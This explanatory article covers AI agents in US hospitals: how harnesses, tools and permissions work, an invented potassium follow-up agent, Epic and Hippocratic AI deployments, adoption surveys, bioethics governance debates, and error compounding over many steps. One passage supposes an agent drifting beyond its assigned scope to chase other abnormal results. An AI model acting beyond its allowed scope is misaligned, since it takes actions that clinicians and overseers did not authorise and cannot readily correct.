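# AI agents in hospitals: how they work, how they fail, and the governance proposed for them

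## What an AI agent is and what hospitals let agents do

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal by repeatedly planning a step, acting through other software, observing the result and adjusting the plan. Most of the AI that hospitals have used so far only takes in a scan or a set of laboratory values and returns a number or a paragraph for a clinician to act on. With the right permissions, an agent can itself order a test, write to a patient or book an appointment, and then go on to the next step without a new instruction.

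Hospitals in the United States now use agents mainly for office work such as billing, scheduling and IT support, and more cautiously for contact with patients. People in the field disagree about how dangerous this is and how soon the dangers will arise. Participants at a New York University summit in February 2026 sought governance principles for such systems, and *AI Ethics 2.0*, an editorial by Liao and Blumenthal-Barby in the July 2026 American Journal of Bioethics, applied the argument to hospitals. Others reply that hospitals hardly let agents act alone. The disagreement is partly about facts, but a surprising amount of it is about what the word "agent" means.

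### The parts of an agent

An AI agent is built around a model, a neural network that takes in text (and often images) and produces text. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time. On its own, a model in a hospital can only produce text.

A model becomes an agent through its harness, the software around it that provides tools, permissions, instructions and memory. In *Agentic artificial intelligence in medicine and biomedical research*, a primer for clinicians, Kantor (2026) explains that the model does the reasoning, while the harness runs the loop, assembles the text the model receives at each turn, keeps the log and enforces the permissions. Two hospitals could therefore run the same model in different harnesses and have very different agents.

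A tool call is a request by the model that another program do something, such as fetch a laboratory result or place an order. The model writes the request in a fixed format, the harness passes it on, and the answer comes back as text. Kantor points out that many tools are deterministic software, so their output can partly check what the model produces. For example, a query to the laboratory system returns the value on file.

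People in this field use "memory" to mean either a model's context window or an agent's persistent memory. The context window is the limited amount of text a model can take in at once, and it starts empty each time the harness calls the model. Persistent memory is information that an agent stores in one session and uses in a later one. It is kept in a database or file outside the model, and the harness fetches it when needed. *Clinical AI agents* (Ardic, 2026), a short review of the field, counts memory as a supporting feature that some agents lack.

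Autonomy is how much an agent may do before a person must approve. It depends mostly on how the agent is set up, rather than on how clever the model is. Ardic likewise treats human oversight as a safeguard that belongs to the deployment, not as a capability of the agent. The same model in the same harness can stop for a signature before every order or before none of them, and the difference may be a few lines in a list of permissions. What triggers the agent also matters. Some agents run only when a person asks, and others run on a schedule. An agent that checks for new results every fifteen minutes has some independence even if a doctor signs each order.

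### An invented example: the potassium agent

In this invented case, a woman of 71 with heart failure takes spironolactone, a drug that helps the heart but tends to raise potassium in the blood. A routine test shows a potassium level of 5.9 millimoles per litre, above the laboratory's upper limit of about 5.0. High potassium can disturb the heart's rhythm, sometimes fatally. But the reading may be a false alarm, because blood cells that burst in the tube leak potassium into the sample. Somebody has to review the result, decide what it means and follow it up, and a busy clinic is most likely to miss the follow-up.

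Suppose the hospital gives this job to an agent, with the instruction to follow up every abnormal potassium result in its outpatient clinics. For this patient the agent:

1. finds the raised result among the day's laboratory reports;
2. reads her chart, including her drugs, her kidney function and her earlier potassium values;
3. orders a repeat blood test;
4. proposes to her doctor that she pause the spironolactone;
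5. messages her to explain the result and ask her to come in for the test;
6. books a visit;
7. stores a note for next time, for instance that her potassium rose on this drug.

In this version the doctor must approve the pause in the drug. Everything else takes effect without a signature.

The steps between finding the result and ordering the test show how the loop works. The harness sends the model its instructions, a list of the available tools and the new result. The model outputs a short plan and a tool call requesting the patient's current drugs. The harness checks that the agent has permission to read drug lists, queries the patient record (the hospital's electronic store of notes, results, orders and messages) and adds the answer to the text for the model's next turn. Spironolactone is on the list, which makes a true rise more likely, so the next output is a request for her kidney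 function. If the laboratory had marked the sample as damaged, the next output might have been only an order for a fresh one. Nobody wrote that branch in advance, which distinguishes an agent from an automated workflow with fixed rules.

The turns continue until the model's output marks the task as finished, the harness reaches a limit, or a step needs a person. Handling one potassium result might take a dozen turns, but the patient's doctor sees one proposal and a new appointment in the calendar. Kantor says that an agent's final output can depend on dozens, hundreds or thousands of model runs, and that the user often never sees their contents.

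### A risk score, a chatbot and an agent

Hospitals already have other kinds of AI that could handle the same blood test. A risk score is a predictive model that turns data from the record into a probability. A chatbot, as the term is used here, drafts text for a person to use.

| System | What it produces for this patient | What happens if nobody looks |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score | A number, say an 18% chance of a hospital stay within a month | Nothing |
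| Chatbot that drafts text | A message in plain language explaining the result | The draft stays unsent |
| Agent | A test order, a message, a booking, a stored note and a proposal about the drug | The order, message, booking and note take effect; the proposal waits |

The right-hand column matters most when a vendor or critic calls something an agent. All three systems can be wrong, but a wrong risk score or draft does harm only if someone believes it or if no one reads it when someone should have, whereas a wrong test order goes to the laboratory without anyone having to act on it.

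These systems can be combined. For example, the potassium agent could call the risk score as a tool and use a drafting model to write its message. In *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026) treat prediction, generation and goal-directed action as converging capabilities that can share one clinical system. They see a greater need in agentic systems for bounded permissions, auditable records, ways to recover from errors and escalation to a human.

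Memorial Hermann (2026), a health system in Houston, uses a drafting system for almost exactly this task. Its assistant, Art, drafts notes to patients about laboratory and imaging results, and clinicians review, edit and personalise each draft. By the health system's own figures, patients sent 32% fewer follow-up messages about test results when clinicians started from Art's draft. If clinicians use the drafts mainly when results are simple, some of that drop comes from the choice of cases.

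### Epic's assistants

Art comes from Epic, whose software holds the patient records at many American hospitals. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026) puts Epic's share of the acute-care market at 43.7%, so many hospitals get their AI from what Epic builds into its software.

When Art, Emmie and Penny launched in August 2025, Advisory Board (2025) described them as generative AI tools. Emmie works in the patient portal, where it can answer questions about laboratory results, propose appointment times and suggest screenings to raise with a doctor. Art summarizes the patient's record for clinicians, and a later version listens to the visit and drafts the note. Penny works on the revenue cycle, which covers billing and collecting payment.

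A year later, in August 2026, Fierce Healthcare reported that more than 300 health organisations used Art's summaries and that 11 health systems used its charting tool for nurses at the bedside. Sutter Health was the first to switch on a conversational version of Emmie, in March 2026. The reported benefits come from Epic and its customers and should be treated with caution. Ochsner Health credited Emmie with saving call-centre staff more than 1,000 hours over ten months, but the conversational version first went live only five months before the report, so the count presumably includes something earlier.

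Liao and Blumenthal-Barby list all three systems as deployed AI agents. Judged by what happens when nobody checks their output, though, most live systems only draft text or answer questions, and Fierce Healthcare calls Art and Penny copilots. The closest thing to an agent in clinical care is used in a redesigned office visit. Emmie questions the patient beforehand and then works with Art to produce a list of topics, which the doctor can use or ignore. In August 2026 this was live at Ochsner and with five physicians elsewhere.

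Epic's next product, Agent Factory, lets hospitals build, run and monitor agents without writing code. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s UGM 2026 preview* (2026) describes these as agents that complete tasks autonomously. Early adopters have it now, and Epic plans wide release in 2027. Epic gave the modest example of an agent that ECU Health built to summarise requests to its transfer centre, which saves an estimated 20 hours a week. But Advisory Board's *What happened at this year's Epic user group meeting* (2026) interprets the direction as a move from supporting workflows to coordinating them. If that is right, many ordinary hospitals will soon be able to build something like the potassium agent, and will have to choose its permissions themselves.

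General-purpose AI companies are also connecting their products to these records. In September 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced an integration that brings authorised patient information from Epic into its product for hospitals (*Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT*). Fierce Healthcare's *ChatGPT for Healthcare unveils new integrations with Epic, public health data sources* describes the use as finding and summarising what is in the record, which corresponds to the chart-reading step in the potassium example.

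### Agents that act without a signature

The clearest cases of agents acting alone are on the telephone and in the back office.

Hippocratic AI makes voice agents that call patients to schedule screenings and tests and to handle follow-up. In an editorial, Liao and Blumenthal-Barby cite the company's own count of over 115 million clinical patient interactions across more than fifty health systems, but they do not define an interaction. The average is around two million per health system, so many of the interactions are probably brief. Even if the true number is much lower, the software has a lot of contact with patients, and no clinician can approve each sentence of a live call before the patient hears it.

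Hospitals describe using simpler agents of the same kind. Becker's Hospital Review's *Emory's AI chief ready for agents* reports that agents at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta remind patients after discharge to fill their prescriptions. They also support blood pressure monitoring at home, where readings outside the safe range go quickly to a human. These agents work much like the potassium agent, except that they don't make the medical decision. HonorHealth in Arizona uses agents for follow-up after discharge and for testing before surgery. Its chief transformation officer told Becker's Hospital Review that patients had been surprisingly accepting, and that the hospital was not yet extending the agents to other departments.

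Administrative agents have the most published figures. Intermountain Health, a system of 33 hospitals based in Salt Lake City, described several of its agents to Becker's Hospital Review. One sorts every incoming IT support ticket. It handled over 150,000 in five months and saved an estimated 20,000 staff hours. If both figures cover the same period, that is about eight minutes a ticket, which seems reasonable. Another agent, the first point of contact for human resources, has resolved about 35,000 employee questions, which Intermountain equates to the work of about 40 full-time posts. Other agents cancel, reschedule and confirm appointments, adjust job advertisements, and compare clinical notes with what each insurer requires. It makes sense for a hospital to start with tasks like ticket sorting, where a mistake wastes someone's morning.

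Some administrative work can affect a patient's care. One example is prior authorisation, an insurer's agreement to cover a treatment before it is given. If a request goes wrong, the patient may have to wait for care. Bruno, Fera and colleagues, writing for the consultancy Deloitte, report that agents at MUSC Health in South Carolina complete 40% of prior authorisations without human involvement. This is the strongest example on record of a hospital letting agents do a whole task without people.

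### Where hospitals hold back

The same executives sound more cautious about clinical decisions. Eric Shelley, a vice president at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, told Becker's Hospital Review that for high-stakes clinical work "we're still in the first inning". Northwestern has had early success with agents in administration, documentation support and coding, where he said the hospital can tolerate some errors. Jane Moran, the chief information and digital officer of Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts, said her organisation had not broadly deployed autonomous clinical agents because governance, security and monitoring had to come first. *The AI tools health systems still won’t deploy* (Bruce, 2026) reports that in October 2026 she was among the technology chiefs who were still naming uses of AI they would not deploy.

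Northwestern also appears among Hippocratic AI's customers in the July editorial. A hospital can, without contradiction, let an agent phone patients about a screening and refuse to let one handle drug orders. A yes or no answer to whether a hospital uses clinical agents therefore conveys very little.

Even ambitious plans leave treatment decisions to clinicians. In November 2026 Cleveland Clinic Abu Dhabi announced that it would become an "autonomous hospital" by 2030. WAM's *Cleveland Clinic Abu Dhabi charts course towards autonomous hospital by 2030* (2026) reports that the term covers documentation, coding, scheduling and logistics, but not direct patient care. Staff will approve what the AI writes before it enters the record. In an Oxford pilot, several agents prepare cancer cases, but a team of clinicians decides the treatment plan.

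Few of the benefits quoted above come from controlled research. Ardic reviewed the field in November 2026 and found mostly technical validation, proof-of-concept systems and conceptual frameworks, with little prospective evaluation in routine care.

### How many hospitals run agents

According to the most quoted figures, 43% of health systems are piloting agents and only 3% use them in live work. The figures come from research by Microsoft, which sells AI to hospitals, and The Health Management Academy, a firm that works with health-system executives. Microsoft's *Assessing healthcare's agentic AI readiness* also reports that a third of respondents had no plans to explore agents within the next year or two.

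The survey covered 30 leaders, and the published percentages fit that number, since 43% is thirteen people, a third is ten, and 3% is one. One more yes would have made the headline figure 7% instead of 3%. Even if the 30 were a random sample of all American health systems, the usual 95% interval would run from almost zero to about 17% for one in thirty, and from a quarter to above 60% for thirteen in thirty. The survey partners also differ slightly on the headline figure, and *The Readiness Gap*, from The Health Management Academy, gives "about 4%" as the share that has moved beyond pilots. The survey still supports the claim that few hospitals ran agents in live work when it took place, but the sample is too small to distinguish 3% from 10%.

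Larger surveys ask different questions. Bruno and colleagues surveyed 100 technology executives in September 2025 and found that 61% were already building and implementing agents or had secured a budget to do so. This mostly doesn't contradict the 3%, because the 61% includes organisations that had only secured a budget, half of the executives worked for health insurers, and every organisation had revenue above $500 million. Size matters, since 65% of the organisations already implementing agents in operations took in more than $5 billion a year. Deloitte, which sells advice on such projects, calls its own findings directional.

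Healthcare Dive reports that in a survey of 150 health-care leaders by the advisory firm Chartis, 17% had fully adopted AI-assisted clinical decision support and nearly half were piloting it. This software informs a clinician's decision but leaves the decision and the action to the clinician. The survey did not ask about agents, but the 17% is a useful ceiling for their adoption. If so few have fully adopted AI that only advises, a low figure for AI that acts is plausible. Both surveys of agents came before Epic showed Agent Factory to the public, so they offer little evidence about adoption at the end of 2026.

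### Agents in name

Another problem with all such counts is that respondents may define "agentic" differently. For *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people in the United States who develop, install or use AI in health care, between August and December 2025. They found no shared definition of the term. Technical developers spoke of planning, memory and tool use, while clinicians and the people who install systems in hospitals tended to mean automating a workflow with concrete steps. One professor of medicine called the term "kind of a buzzword", and a fellow in AI ethics would not apply it to most current systems because they do one task and stop.

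The interviewees agreed much more about autonomy. Nearly all said current systems need continuing human oversight, and a clinical AI researcher rated them "0% autonomous". A typical success in the interviews is an assistant for programming deep brain stimulators, the implants that treat some movement disorders. It cuts the clinician's time per patient from fifteen minutes to five, and the clinician still reviews the settings before they take effect. The interviewees saw agents working in documentation, billing, scheduling and prior authorisation, but thought autonomous diagnosis and real-time intervention in acute care were out of reach.

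Some of the obstacles are administrative rather than about safety. One participant described ordering a wheelchair, which involves nurses, doctors, administrators and many forms. An agent that fills in the forms still leaves the harder work of coordinating the staff.

In a preprint, Aránguiz Dias and colleagues conclude that fully autonomous AI does not exist in clinical settings, and that autonomy remains tightly constrained even in administration. The clinical conclusion fits what Northwestern and Mass General Brigham say about their own wards, but the administrative one is too strong, given MUSC's prior authorisations. The researchers interviewed twenty people, including several students and researchers, whom they recruited partly through participants' referrals. These interviews are good evidence of how people in the field talk, but weaker evidence of what every hospital's billing office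 is running. The researchers also say that autonomy in deployment is decreasing, but they cannot show a trend because they interviewed people over five months and did not follow any system over time.

This removes one common argument that the matter is urgent. Liao and Blumenthal-Barby write that agentic systems are already at work across health care. They are right about the telephone calls, but much of the rest of their list is software that drafts things for people to read. The number of products labeled "agent" is a poor guide to what patients are exposed to. A better measure is the number of actions that take effect before a person has looked at them. By that measure, calls to patients and insurance paperwork rank first, and very few of the actions are changes to a patient's drugs.

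This restraint may not last. The people Aránguiz Dias and colleagues interviewed complained of errors and inconsistency, but they also attributed the restraint to liability, regulation and trust, and a hospital under financial pressure can quickly change its view of those. The potassium agent could start pausing drugs by itself if the hospital changed its permissions, without a new model. Loose use of the label "agent" is already harmful because, when a system fails, its developer can say it was merely a tool and the hospital can point to marketing that promised autonomy, while the clinician who signed remains liable.

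## The case made by the New York summit and the bioethics editorials

The bioethicists' case for new rules on hospital agents began at a summit on governing frontier AI of every kind, which New York University (NYU) and KAIST, a South Korean university of science and technology, held on 6 and 7 February 2026. Liao and Blumenthal-Barby applied the argument from the summit to hospitals in their July editorial. In August the same journal ran another editorial on agents, which raised rather different concerns.

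### The summit

Sixty people from universities, government, industry and civil society took part in the summit. KAIST's *NYU - KAIST AI Summit on Frontier AI Governance* (2026) lists staff of Meta, Google DeepMind, IBM, Amazon, Anthropic, TikTok and Hugging Face among them, so several companies that would have to follow any rules had staff there. The keynotes it lists covered subjects such as Korea's AI law, the EU AI Act and American politics, and none was about medicine.

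The organisers wanted recommendations that people could act on, and three working groups had been preparing since December. The group on governance requirements discussed closer monitoring of high-risk systems, while the group on institutional architecture considered what sort of body should provide oversight. The group on implementation pathways looked for short-term tools and company standards that would work without international regulation yet in place. In New York the participants argued over the proposals and then voted.

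They looked at three existing models for an oversight body. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether drugs and many medical devices may go on sale in the United States. Institutional review boards (IRBs) are committees at universities and hospitals that approve research on people. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft and airlines, and can ground them later. The IRB is the closest fit for a hospital because it is local and can stop a study that has already begun. But an IRB approves a written protocol, and an agent doesn't produce its plan until it runs.

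Neither university seems to have published the recommendations or the votes, so it is hard to say what the participants recommended. KAIST reports agreement that strong professional and oversight standards, shared responsibility and accountability would help, with international human rights as a foundation, but few people would disagree with that. NYU's *Governance is a Grind* (2026), published more than six months after the event, lists the questions put to the public panel (what governance is missing, what other countries can teach, and what is politically possible now) but does not include the text of any principles.

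The July editorial seems to be the most specific public statement from the summit, at least for hospitals. Liao directs the NYU centre that co-organised the meeting, so he knows what happened there. Still, the editorial has only the authority of its two authors, and outsiders cannot check how much of it the other participants would endorse.

### The July editorial's argument

Liao and Blumenthal-Barby start from four features of frontier AI, which are easiest to see in the potassium agent:

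- **Dynamism.** The risk changes after approval, because the system updates, drifts or develops behaviour that nobody designed. The agent might do worse after the laboratory changes how it reports damaged samples.
- **Autonomy.** The system carries out longer chains of actions with less oversight, and may end up working well outside its original scope. An agent meant to follow up potassium results could start chasing other abnormal values it comes across.
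- **Interaction.** Several systems that share data or trigger one another can produce risks that none would create alone. A repeat test might set off a billing agent, and then a scheduling agent.
- **Context-dependence.** Risk depends on where the system works, on which patients, with how much autonomy, and on whether anyone can undo its decisions. A needless blood test is a nuisance for most outpatients and a bigger problem for a frail patient who lives two hours away.

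The authors don't spell out every step of their argument, but it seems to go as follows. A single approval is not enough if risk changes over time. If risk depends on the setting, a regulator or vendor far from the ward cannot judge it alone. If systems interact, someone has to assess them together, and usually only the hospital can. Greater autonomy makes each of these problems more urgent because fewer people will notice a mistake before it takes effect.

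Liao and Blumenthal-Barby conclude that oversight should move from judging individual models to governing institutions, and from classifying a system once to monitoring it continuously. They call this AI Ethics 2.0, in contrast to a first wave of work on whether a given algorithm was fair, transparent and respectful of privacy. They want hospitals to begin without waiting for legislation, and propose standing oversight bodies, repeated review, training requirements for professionals and tougher vendor contracts.

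Their best argument for starting now is that hospitals already govern AI, whether they mean to or not. They do so each time they buy or pilot a tool, or let clinicians use one without formal oversight. A hospital that builds an agent in Epic's Agent Factory and keeps the default permissions has decided how much the agent may do, even if no committee discussed it.

### Whether agents are "categorically different"

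Liao and Blumenthal-Barby call frontier systems "something categorically different" from narrower tools such as a diagnostic algorithm or a billing classifier. Ranisch and Salloch (2026) also distinguish agentic AI from conventional generative AI in *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship*. Kantor describes the move from chatbots to agents as a change of regime. Yet each of the four features is found in machines and software that hospitals have used for years.

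On dynamism, Yang, Liu and Liu (2026), in *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance*, count drift among the risks already visible in clinical AI, because patient populations, data feeds and working routines change after a hospital installs a model. Regulators have started to respond. The FDA lets manufacturers plan some software changes in advance, and the EU AI Act imposes duties on providers of high-risk systems after sale. Yang and colleagues say that current oversight should not "be characterized as purely static or reactive", though the July editorial describes it in much those terms. But they also think the FDA's approach suits planned, bounded changes much better than unexpected shifts in systems built on general-purpose models, which gives the editorial good support on that narrower point.

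Autonomy in medicine predates AI agents. An implanted defibrillator detects a dangerous heart rhythm and delivers a shock without anyone's approval, and some insulin pumps adjust the dose every few minutes. These devices act directly on the patient's body, which the potassium agent is not allowed to do. Such an insulin pump is more autonomous than almost any agent now used in a hospital, if autonomy is measured by the number of actions that take effect before a person reviews them. Yang and colleagues class agents that do multi-step work with little real-time review as mainly an emerging risk that goes beyond most current deployments.

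Hospital systems also interact already. A laboratory system passes a result to the patient record, the record triggers an alert, and the alert may hold up an order at the pharmacy. According to *Ethical issues in multi-agent AI systems for healthcare*, a narrative review, the seven ethical challenges of multi-agent systems closely match principles and requirements already in World Health Organization guidance and the EU AI Act, such as logging and human oversight. The Cooperative AI Foundation takes the opposite view in *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, which introduces a memo from a 2026 workshop in Paris. It says current frameworks are not equipped for the system-level risks. These views can both be partly right. Requiring a log for each agent is sensible, but two agents whose logs show no errors can still order the same blood test for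 the same patient.

Context-dependence is the least novel of the four. Many hospitals keep concentrated potassium chloride out of ordinary ward stock but allow it in intensive care, where staff can monitor the patient's heart. *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* notes that classification under the EU AI Act likewise depends on a system's intended purpose and specific use, so an agent is not automatically high-risk just because it works in health care.

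Unlike older machines, an agent has an open-ended list of things it can do. A defibrillator has a handful of possible actions, and its engineers knew all of them when they designed it. Suppose the potassium agent calls one of ten tools on each of twelve turns to handle a result. Even ignoring what the model writes in each call, there are a trillion possible sequences. Most would make no sense and the harness would block many of them, but nobody can test more than a tiny sample before approval. One-time approval is therefore weak even for an agent that never changes, which is a better argument for continuous oversight than the editorial's argument about drift.

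Several reviewers of the field reach similar conclusions. Baydili and colleagues want evaluation to cover the whole path from decision to action instead of a single output. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology*, a roadmap for kidney medicine, argues that safety depends on how an agent interacts with clinicians, patients and institutional processes as well as on the algorithm. The roadmap would still let an agent monitor laboratory values and identify missing tests automatically, within limits set by the hospital, so it would permit the first part of the potassium agent's job.

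Hospital staff already have all four features. A junior doctor's performance changes over time, she works alone at night, she hands patients over to colleagues, and she may be safe on one ward but not on another. Agents may be categorically different from devices, but they are less obviously different from employees, whom hospitals already oversee continuously rather than approve once. The comparison is limited because a doctor who tends to overlook damaged blood samples affects her own patients, while the same fault in the potassium agent affects every clinic that uses it on the same morning.

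So "categorically different" is too strong for any single feature but fairly reasonable for the combination. The case for continuous monitoring holds either way, because drift in ordinary risk scores would be enough to justify it. A hospital that puts off monitoring until it has "real" agents has misunderstood the problem. Some of the evidence Liao and Blumenthal-Barby cite on clinicians deferring to machines comes from decision support, whereas *Ethical Risks of Medical AI Agents and a Governance Framework*, a systematic review, distinguishes core agentic systems from adjacent medical AI tools. Findings about software that advises may well apply to software that acts, but this still needs to be shown.

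### The objection to "frontier"

*Reflections from the KAIST–NYU AI Governance Summit*, an attendee's account by Ryanna, reports that an unnamed keynote speaker criticized the word "frontier" in a closed session. He argued that the word is already a political choice, because it implies a hierarchy and makes competition seem natural. He added that the benchmarks people use to define the frontier are unstable, so developers may be racing towards something they cannot define and measuring their progress with tools they cannot fully trust.

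The history of the term gives him some support. CFG's *Policy Recommendations for the South Korea AI Safety Summit* puts the boundary at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. CFG, a think tank, chose the number to mark an "unknown frontier" of systems whose safety nobody has established, and recommends raising it if models above the line turn out to be safe. This is a sensible way to direct attention, but it means that policymakers decide where the frontier is. Their reasons for drawing it also had little to do with hospitals. TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that the EU and 27 nations agreed at the Seoul summit in 2024 to work together on risk thresholds for frontier models that could assist in building biological and chemical weapons.

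Liao and Blumenthal-Barby use "frontier" loosely. Early in the editorial, they equate frontier AIs with agentic systems, but a paragraph later they treat agentic systems as one kind of frontier AI. Neither use fits what hospitals run. A hospital might run the potassium agent, which can order tests and message patients, on a cheap two-year-old model. It might use the newest model on the market only to summarise charts, which a doctor may or may not read. A rule for "frontier" systems would then have the hospital's ethics committee review the chart summaries rather than the potassium agent.

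For hospitals, the objection to the word "frontier" is right but barely weakens the editorial's argument. Whether a model counts as frontier depends on benchmarks and training budgets that a hospital cannot check. Everything useful in the editorial could be restated in terms of what a hospital can check, such as which tools an agent has and which actions need a signature.

Ryanna also reports a more damaging objection. Current rules assess each AI system separately, but several systems can do serious harm in combination even if none of them counts as high-risk alone. She says neither the EU AI Act nor Korea's Basic Act allows for this, and someone at the summit compared the current approach to early environmental law, which targeted single sources of pollution and missed the cumulative damage. The editorial recognises the problem in its interaction premise and calls for governing the whole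 ecosystem. But the hospital bodies it proposes would approve, suspend or withdraw deployments, and they could repeat this mistake on a smaller scale unless they also review the deployments together.

### Who should act, and for whom

The advice not to wait for legislation is practical, because hospitals will be setting permissions for agents long before most legislatures agree on rules for them. But the summit's own models depend largely on federal law. Congress gave the FDA and the FAA their powers, and universities and hospitals run IRBs in large part because federal rules require them. An AI committee that a hospital sets up voluntarily answers to the same executives who want the savings from the agent, and they can overrule or understaff it.

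Michelle Mello, Jessica Roberts and Peter Childs instead recommend that states require health-care organisations and insurers to adopt an AI governance process, according to the Greenwall Foundation's summary of their article. They accept that a patchwork of state laws is imperfect, but think it can fill gaps and reveal what works. The two positions are compatible, since a hospital can start now and a state can make the practice compulsory later. They differ mainly in which hospitals they reach. Voluntary governance will probably appeal most to hospitals that are already careful, rather than to the ones that worry people.

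Liao and Blumenthal-Barby ask for ethical, clinical and technical expertise on these bodies but do not mention patients. In *Engaging Patients in AI Governance*, Mello, Nag and colleagues (2026) describe this as normal in the United States, where clinicians, data scientists and ethicists dominate AI governance and patients are largely absent. At Stanford Health Care, the team that assesses the ethics of AI tools recruited 14 patients, and Mello reports that their involvement improved the process. This shows that patients can be involved despite the technical difficulty, but it is weaker evidence of how much difference they make, because Mello and her co-authors took part in the programme they are praising.

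The editorial barely discusses what agents are for. The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, argues in a briefing that responsible use needs a positive vision that sets the aims and limits of automation, instead of leaving them to efficiency and opportunity. BMJ Future Health (2026) reports a related concern from a June roundtable of ten regulators, health-service leaders, policy thinkers and technology executives, which it ran with funding from the assurance company DNV. The participants worried that agents could accelerate flawed workflows. For example, if half the high potassium readings came from samples that sat too long in a courier's van, an agent that handled potassium results flawlessly would quickly call all those patients back for another test, and the hospital would have less reason to fix the delay.

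Liao and Blumenthal-Barby also acknowledge the promise of benefits in half a sentence and never weigh it against the harm of delay. If the agent catches dangerous results that a busy clinic would have missed, each month of extra review harms patients. An editorial can't cover everything, but a hospital committee would have to consider this harm. Ryanna recounts a remark by Rorry Daniels of the Asia Society Policy Institute that Western discussions tend to treat AI as a risk to manage, while much of Asia treats it as a "force multiplier" for immediate problems.

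### The August editorial

In *Reimagining Bioethics in the Era of AI Agents*, Stroud and Sharp (2026) ask how agents will affect bioethicists' own work. They expect pressure to use agents in ethics work as health systems look for efficiencies, and they urge bioethicists to start thinking about which uses are acceptable.

Stroud and Sharp suggest that an agent might help in hospital ethics consultations by summarising a patient's record, finding the relevant laws and policies, drafting the note of a family meeting or talking to patients to clarify their values. Developers are also working on systems that analyse the ethics of a case. One proposal, the Bioethics Artificial Intelligence Advisory framework, applies several ethical theories to the same case, and an ethicist might use something like it for a second opinion. Stroud and Sharp think such systems could be most useful in hospitals with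 no ethics service. They also foresee tutoring agents and simulated cases for teaching.

They define an AI agent as a generative system that "autonomously executes multi-step tasks with limited human oversight". Several of their examples don't obviously meet that definition, such as drafting a note for an ethicist to read, which is ordinary chatbot work. Others do, such as agents that conduct research interviews by themselves.

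The proposals for research are the most doubtful. Developers are building systems that simulate focus groups with predefined personalities, which would make qualitative studies much cheaper. But researchers ask patients about an agent to learn what its designers hadn't thought of, and simulated patients are a poor source of that. Real patients, such as Stanford's 14, cost more but can raise complaints that nobody wrote into a prompt.

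Stroud and Sharp acknowledge uncertainties, such as whether a documentation tool would capture the subtle agreements and disagreements in a conversation about the goals of a patient's care. In an ethics consultation, a relative's hesitation may be the most important thing in the meeting. Stroud and Sharp also observe that bioethicists have been more sceptical of agents than other health professionals have, and advise bioethicists to learn from fields such as radiology that adopted AI early.

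Stroud and Sharp leave it to individual practitioners to judge which tools suit their work, which is hard to reconcile with the July editorial. Liao and Blumenthal-Barby argue there that letting clinicians use AI without formal oversight is the kind of unexamined decision hospitals should stop making. If the potassium agent needs a committee's approval to book a blood test, an agent that interviews a dying patient about her values should probably need it too, even when a committee member wants to use it.

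## Planning: how errors build up over many steps

Nobody can test every sequence of actions an agent could take, so a hospital needs to know how often a typical sequence succeeds. That depends on how many steps it has, how often each step goes wrong and how often the agent corrects its own mistakes.

An agent's plan is part of the text the model receives on each turn, and the model can revise the plan when a tool returns something unexpected. But that text is the model's only information about the patient, so an early mistake in it becomes part of the evidence for every later step.

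Suppose the laboratory recorded that the potassium sample was damaged, but did so in a comment field that the agent never requested. The agent treats 5.9 as a true reading. It finds spironolactone on the drug list, which seems to explain the result, and proposes that the doctor pause it. It tells the patient that her potassium is high and records that it rose on this drug. Each step is sensible given the ones before it, and a doctor who saw only the proposal would find little to object to.

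### The arithmetic of long tasks

In the simplest model, a task has n steps, each step succeeds independently with probability p, and a single failed step ruins the task. The whole task then succeeds with probability p<sup>n</sup>. An agent that gets 98% of its steps right would complete about 67% of its 20-step tasks and 36% of its 50-step tasks. To complete 99% of its 20-step tasks, it could fail only about one step in 2,000.

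An agent completes many more tasks if it can repair its own errors. If it notices and repairs 80% of them, the rate of lasting errors falls from 2% to 0.4% per step, and it completes about 92% of 20-step tasks instead of 67%. Its success rate would fall to 67% only on tasks of about 100 steps.

Most agents have some way to correct their errors. Njei, Al-Ajlouni and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents in healthcare research*, reviewed 43 studies and found self-correction to be a core mechanism in every type of agent. One agent, for example, runs the code it has written and debugs it when it fails. But failing to fetch a laboratory comment produces no error message to prompt a correction.

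*MedToolFault and MedGuard* (Zhan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured something close to a repair rate. It took tasks that an agent could already do in a simulated patient record and introduced a fault in one of the agent's tools. For example, a search returned an outdated result or another patient's data, or a request timed out. Depending on the model, the agents failed in 32% to 68% of these runs, so they succeeded in between about a third and two thirds. That slightly overstates how often they recovered from a fault, because it includes runs in which the agent never reached the faulty tool. The models were small and open, with at most 14 billion parameters. Frontier models would probably do better, but a repair rate of 80% would still need to be measured before anyone relied on it.

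### Where the steps are not independent

In practice, an agent's errors are not independent. An early mistake does more damage than a late one because more actions depend on it, whereas in the simple model the two are equally bad because either ruins the task. An early mistake is also harder to repair. Once the agent has found a drug that explains the high potassium, for example, it has less reason to go back and check the sample. If the same AI model does the checking, it may also miss the same problem again.

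Errors also cluster in difficult cases, so the simple formula underestimates the average success rate. In the extreme case, where an agent gets either all 20 steps right or all 20 wrong, a 98% success rate per step gives a 98% success rate per task. The other 2% of tasks would go very badly, though, because every step would be wrong.

In the formula, every extra step also counts only as another chance to fail, but some steps let an agent find its mistakes. Fetching the sample comment would have added a step to the potassium task and made it safer.

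### Tests on simulated patient records

*MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) was the early standard test for agents that work in patient records. It has 300 tasks in ten categories, using the records of 100 patients. Two internal-medicine physicians wrote the tasks, which include choosing a dose of potassium replacement, according to *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests for language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 had the best original score, 69.67%, according to Stanford HAI's *Stanford develops real world benchmarks for healthcare AI agents*.

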